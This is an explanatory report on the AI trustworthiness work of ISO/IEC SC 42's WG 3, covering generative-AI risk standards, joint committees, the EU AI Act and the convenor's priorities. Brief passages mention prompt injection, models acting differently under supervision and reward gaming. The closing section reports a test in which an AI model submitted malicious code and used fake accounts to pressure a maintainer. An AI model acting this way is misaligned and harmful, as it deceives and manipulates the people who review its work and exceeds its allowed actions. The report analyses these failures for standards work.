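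The part of the robustness draft most relevant to agents covers "reachability", or whether an agent controlled by a network can end up in a particular set of states. Testers run many sequences of actions and see where they lead. According to the draft, sampling can miss dangerous sequences, especially if the surroundings respond unpredictably. The draft recommends statistical methods only where the output space is small enough. A language model chooses from many thousands of word fragments at every step, so by the draft's advice the method does not suit an agent that writes free text or code. It might work for an agent with a short list of permitted actions.

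WG 3's main response to newer systems is TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI. China's national body, SAC, made the case for it in *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), which named An Qing of Alibaba as project leader. SAC argued that ISO/IEC 23894 lacked objectives and risk sources specific to generative AI, and that no standard defined who was responsible for which risks. Defining responsibility matters more with general-purpose models because several companies are often involved. If a hospital buys a chatbot from a software firm that built it on another company's model, the hospital cannot inspect the training data. SAC pointed out that it is inefficient to make people responsible for stages they do not control.

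The outline from June 2024 lists eight objectives and marks two as new for generative AI: accuracy of content, and avoiding catastrophic threats from generated knowledge, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. It also covers models that behave differently when supervised, and prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the material a model reads. These problems are also serious for agents, but SAC mentioned agents only as one application of generated content, and none of the outline's headings concerns agents' tools, permissions or interactions with each other.

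Another weakness is the objective on accuracy, under which content should "align with mainstream social values". In its own ethics report, WG 3 avoids endorsing any set of values, and what is mainstream in one country may be offensive or illegal in another. The outline's section on fairness refers to the "various preferences in society", which is hard to reconcile with a single set of mainstream values. The experts may have since changed this wording.

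Work on the project began in February 2025, according to DIN's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*. ISO's records show that the project reached the committee draft stage on 8 May 2026, almost nine months later than SAC had planned. SAC aimed for publication in January 2027, which now looks optimistic because the draft still has to go through comments and a ballot.

The SC 42 plan of September 2025 lists work on agents under groups other than WG 3. WG 2 planned to look at data management for agents within a year, and WG 4 planned to identify possible projects on agents within three years. The joint group on language processing was considering work on the robustness and bias of language systems, also within three years. None of WG 3's known projects is specifically about agents, though the group may have had ideas for such work, since the plan does not include a roadmap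 for it.

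## Work with other committees and Filip's stated priorities

Other committees were already working on most of WG 3's subjects when SC 42 formed the group. Within JTC 1, SC 7 wrote standards on software quality and testing, SC 27 on security and privacy, and SC 40 on the governance of IT. WG 3 coordinates with them mainly through liaisons and joint working groups.

A liaison lets two committees follow each other's work. They exchange drafts, and each can appoint a representative who attends the other's meetings and passes on comments. The representative cannot vote, and the other committee can reject the comments. If SC 27 thought a WG 3 draft handled privacy poorly, its representative could explain the problem, but WG 3's experts would still decide what to write.

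In a joint working group, experts from both committees write the text. Each committee usually appoints its own convenor, and drafts can go to the members of both for a vote. One committee handles the administration, and committees care which one. In October 2018, according to Diab, SC 42 supported a joint group with SC 40 only if SC 42 ran it. SC 42 has administered all seven of its joint groups. A joint group gives the partner committee real influence over the text, but a project that moves into one leaves WG 3.

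| Partner | Subject | Link |
|---|---|---|
| SC 7 | Software quality and testing | Liaison on quality, joint group (JWG 2) on testing |
| IEC SC 65A | Functional safety | Joint group (JWG 4) |
| SC 27 | Security and privacy | "Enhanced" liaison, with an SC 42 ad hoc group to support it |
| SC 40 | Governance of IT | Liaison; the joint group (JWG 1) closed in 2022 |
| ISO CASCO | Conformity assessment | Joint group (JWG 6) |
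| JTC 1/WG 13 | Trustworthiness in all IT | Representatives in both directions |

### Testing and functional safety

The work on testing began as a proposal in WG 3, and SC 42 took it to SC 7 in 2021. The two committees numbered JWG 2's document TS 29119-11, as part of SC 7's existing series on software testing, and agreed that SC 7 would maintain it after publication.

Although SC 42 and SC 7 shared JWG 2, SC 7 later proposed a separate standard on testing machine learning systems. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee objected to "significant overlap" with what JWG 2 was already writing. It wanted SC 7 to drop the project and contribute anything missing to JWG 2. Failing that, it wanted SC 7 to let JWG 2 write the new standard.

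Six months later, on JWG 2's recommendation, SC 42 agreed to a new series with its own number, ISO/IEC 42119. One part covers verification and validation, which SC 42 had asked WG 3 to study in 2019. By September 2025 JWG 2 was planning seven more parts, including separate ones for systems that keep learning after release and systems that don't.

Functional safety moved with less friction. WG 3 started a Technical Report on it in April 2020, and a year later SC 42 invited comments from SC 65A, the IEC committee for the subject. Both committees approved JWG 4 in 2023. WG 3's report, TR 5469, came out in 2024, and JWG 4 is now writing the follow-up, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. It covers three situations:

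- AI carries out a safety function, as when a camera system stops a robot because a person has come too close.
- Conventional equipment keeps an AI system safe. A mechanical speed limiter on an AI-controlled vehicle would be an example.
- Engineers use AI to design or check safety functions.

WG 3 wrote the survey, and the joint group is writing the requirements. Joint authorship probably makes the requirements more credible to safety engineers, who already work to SC 65A's standards. Riccardo Mariani, who co-edited TR 5469, brought some of the expertise with him as JWG 4's convenor for SC 42. The joint group has not been quick. SC 42 planned to publish TS 22440 in April 2026, but in its September 2025 plan the ballots on the committee draft and the final text were both still to come.

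### Quality, security, oversight and certification

WG 3 kept the quality model for AI, but the model belongs to SQuaRE, SC 7's family of software quality standards. When SC 7 revises those standards, WG 3 has to follow. One purpose of the second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is to update its references to them. Filip thanked SC 7's liaison, Domenico Natale, for "invaluable input" to both of WG 3's quality documents, so the two committees seem to work well together.

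WG 3 mostly follows SC 27 on security and privacy. In April 2019 SC 42 asked WG 3 to review an SC 27 study of AI's impact on privacy and comment within about two months. SC 42 set up its ad hoc group for SC 27 that October and has renewed it several times. The work is hard to divide because an attack on an AI system concerns both committees. Data poisoning, for example, is both a security and a robustness problem, and a liaison cannot decide which committee should write the requirement.

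The division of work is clearer for human oversight. In his October 2024 report, Filip described WG 3's guidance on oversight as "bottom up" work, which starts from the technical means of controlling a system. The "top down" half concerns governance and management. For example, an operator needs a working stop button, and management has to decide who may press it and make sure they know when to. The top-down half builds on ISO/IEC 38507, on the governance of AI, which the joint group with SC 40 finished before it closed. Filip left open whether the new work needed an enhanced liaison or another joint group. A year later, according to ETUC, the plan was to set requirements for managing oversight and give guidance on governing it.

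CASCO writes ISO's rules for conformity assessment, including certification. Its joint group with SC 42 is preparing ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for people who design certification schemes for AI systems. WG 3 contributes indirectly, using its preliminary item on trustworthiness labels to collect ideas and pass them on to CASCO. The deletion of audit processes from the nudging standard fits this division of labour, in which WG 3 describes what a system should achieve and leaves the certification scheme to others.

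### WG 13 and trustworthiness in all of IT

JTC 1 has its own working group called "Trustworthiness", WG 13, which is easy to confuse with WG 3 but covers information technology in general. Its terms of reference, in ISO/IEC JTC 1/WG 13's *Trustworthiness* (2026), include a conceptual model, shared terms and an inventory of related standards, but exclude "domain specific" documents within the scope of JTC 1's subcommittees. WG 13 can therefore define reliability for all IT systems, while WG 3 is responsible for assessing the reliability of an AI system.

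WG 3 published its overview of AI trustworthiness in 2020, two years before WG 13's vocabulary came out, although ideally the general documents would have come first. WG 13's main project, ISO/IEC 31303, on the concepts of trustworthiness, was still a draft standard in October 2026. WG 3 has had to develop much of its terminology without a finished general framework, and some of its terms may need to change when 31303 is published.

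One of the two editors of 31303, Patrick Bezombes, is also WG 13's representative to SC 42, which should help keep the terms aligned. But WG 13's convenor, Johann Amsenga, announced their resignation just before the September 2026 meeting, and the call for a successor won't come until spring 2027.

### Joint development with Europe's JTC 21

JTC 21 writes AI standards for CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. The Vienna Agreement, between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement, between IEC and CENELEC, allow the international and European bodies to develop a single text. One side leads the drafting, and the members of both vote on the draft in parallel. In October 2022, SC 42 set up an ad hoc group to consider which JTC 21 projects could become joint projects.

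SC 42 led WG 3's project on the transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, and held a parallel ballot with JTC 21. ETUC expected the standard to influence some of JTC 21's own standards.

SC 42 and JTC 21 also jointly developed TS 12791, the specification on unwanted bias. SC 42 moved it to a 36-month schedule to allow time for a second draft ballot with JTC 21. In September 2025, JTC 21 was still writing a separate European standard on bias, with requirements for managing it.

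The nudging project began in JTC 21, and SC 42 then took the lead. The existing European draft did not save the time it should have, because staff had to transfer the text by hand between the two drafting platforms, JTC 21 supplied the wrong details for the editor, and the ballot on starting the project drew what Filip called "challenging" comments. The draft also had to satisfy countries that had no part in writing it, and participants at the first international meetings agreed on major changes. Filip asked whether the schedule could change at all, given the earlier work in Europe, and SC 42 later extended it.

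ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed the applicability of the two agreements as a challenge for 2024. A year later, it reported this challenge as resolved, but described only continued cooperation on projects and continued talks with the ISO and IEC secretariat and JTC 1's leaders. That sounds more like a working arrangement than a solution. In October 2024, SC 42 had also asked its ad hoc group on JTC 21 to consider whether to disband and let SC 42's members vote directly on joint projects.

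### Why an ISO/IEC document does not give a presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. It must still comply with the law, but it no longer has to justify its own method in detail.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that this effect comes from citation in the EU's Official Journal, not from the standard itself. The European Commission first asks for standards on particular provisions. JTC 21 drafts them and adds an "Annex Z", which matches each requirement in the standard to a provision of the law. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the match, the national standards bodies vote, and citation follows. JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2025),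 describes the result as a "formally recognized path" for implementing the requirements.

A WG 3 document has not been through this process. A company can still use it as evidence, but has to argue that following it satisfies the Act. Adopting the text as a European standard does not change that, because adoption does not amount to a citation. CEN-CENELEC have published ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged as a European standard, and in 2025 JTC 21 accepted a proposal to adopt SC 42's management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, with 21 in favour, none against and 5 abstentions.

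Critics say that the texts themselves fit the Act poorly, and their best example is risk management. ISO/IEC 23894 ties risk to the organisation's own objectives, while the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 evidently sees a gap, because it is writing a separate risk management standard with its own requirements.

Another problem is that much of WG 3's output is guidance, worded as recommendations ("should") rather than requirements ("shall"). An assessor cannot fail a company for ignoring a recommendation. Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, in *Ontology-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards*, call it "a complex challenge" to work out how far complying with standards also means complying with the law.

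Bisconti and Galisai argue that European standards should import or refer to clauses from international standards where possible, because those standards already contain many of the processes the Act needs. Companies that sell in several regions would then face fewer conflicting rules. Where the Act creates a duty with no international counterpart, they want the European text to be precise, because a vague Annex Z weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely. JTC 21 has a similar policy. According to the policy magazine The European Files, JTC 21 writes its own standards but can adopt SC 42's where relevant, to keep European and international standards aligned. CEN-CENELEC (2025) reported that Hallensleben made the same case in Shanghai in July 2025.

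This reply works well for vocabulary and general processes, since Europe has little reason to invent a second taxonomy of transparency. It works less well for robustness, where WG 3 leaves each organisation to choose its own threshold. But Bisconti and Galisai doubt that any general standard could do better, since a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave thresholds to separate standards for each sector.

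JTC 21 has found robustness difficult too. By September 2025 it had split its main trustworthiness standard in two. The part on human oversight, transparency and logging was further along than the part on accuracy and robustness, although robustness is the subject of WG 3's longest series.

An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). As of late 2026, companies therefore do not yet need a presumption of conformity with those duties, and JTC 21 has more time to finish the standards that could provide one.

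### Filip's priorities from 2019 to 2024

In 2019 and 2020, Filip stated his priorities to the public as convenor and as a researcher at ADAPT. His 2024 list of priorities comes from a report to SC 42 on the group's work, so it is partly the group's.

The abstract of his talk at the University of Limerick probably dates from the second half of 2019, because it links to an IEC interview from July 2019. In the abstract, he calls trustworthiness and transparency "the biggest current topics in global ICT standardization". The talk was about transparent AI systems and also about making standards work itself more open, for instance by cooperating with open source projects, so he seems to mean transparency in both senses.

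Filip's best-known remarks are in *It's all about trust* (ISO, 2019), an article in the November–December issue of ISO's magazine. He said that people "fear AI for the wrong reasons", meaning a doomsday caused by a malicious machine. He thought "a far bigger issue" was that a lack of transparency would let a deep-learning system make a decision that a human should have checked.

"We can never guarantee user trust", Filip said, but standards writers can analyse the aspects of trustworthiness and recommend good practice. This limit is sensible because a standard can help to make a system deserve trust, but people may still distrust a safe system or rely on a dangerous one.

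In June 2020, when WG 3 published its overview, Filip told the ADAPT Centre (2020) that AI systems must be trustworthy, robust, controllable and verifiable "over their entire lifecycle". He also co-wrote two academic works on agreement between countries. In *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020) asked whether human rights agreements could support global standards when societies rank and trade off rights differently. In *An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI*, Lewis, Filip and Pandit (2021) warned that the field could become highly fragmented without mappings between the many standards, regulations and company policies.

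His October 2024 report has three "key issues":

- Projects and working groups used clashing terms. Besides "oversight", Filip listed explainability, interpretability, transparency, automation, and verification and validation. SC 42 gave this problem to WG 1 that week and told it to plan a review of the main AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989.
- WG 3 had to keep turning the gaps it found into proposals for new projects.
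- The group needed standards with verifiable requirements "suitable to be harmonized with regulations". Filip tied this to the relationship with JTC 21, where he has also headed Ireland's delegation, according to CPDP.

The last of these priorities is close to what the critics say about the AI Act. In 2019 Filip talked about recommending good practice, and by 2024 he wanted checkable requirements that regulators could use. The Act's adoption in between probably explains much of the difference, though people also say different things in a magazine interview than in a committee report. WG 3 has only partly followed this priority, since several of its newer drafts still give only guidance.

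### How the 2019 remark has aged

In 2019, Filip said that a malicious machine was the wrong thing to fear and that unchecked decisions by opaque systems were a bigger problem. He does not appear to have published a later list of priorities, and his view of AI risk may have changed since then.

The first claim looks weaker now. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, have warned publicly that people could lose control of advanced AI. Other experts disagree, but these warnings are hard to dismiss as the fears of people who do not understand the technology. Filip was still partly right about malice, because a system could become dangerous without any. Researchers commonly worry, for example, that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models learn to game the grading.

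An incident from July 2026 is more relevant to the second claim. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. The test gave the model internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so it is poor evidence of how often such behavior occurs in normal use.

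Suppose an agent submits harmful code to a software project and uses fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who reviews new code, into accepting it. A human would still check the decision but might get it wrong. A standard that requires only a human check would not address this kind of failure. It would also have to cover cases where the system tries to manipulate the person doing the checking.
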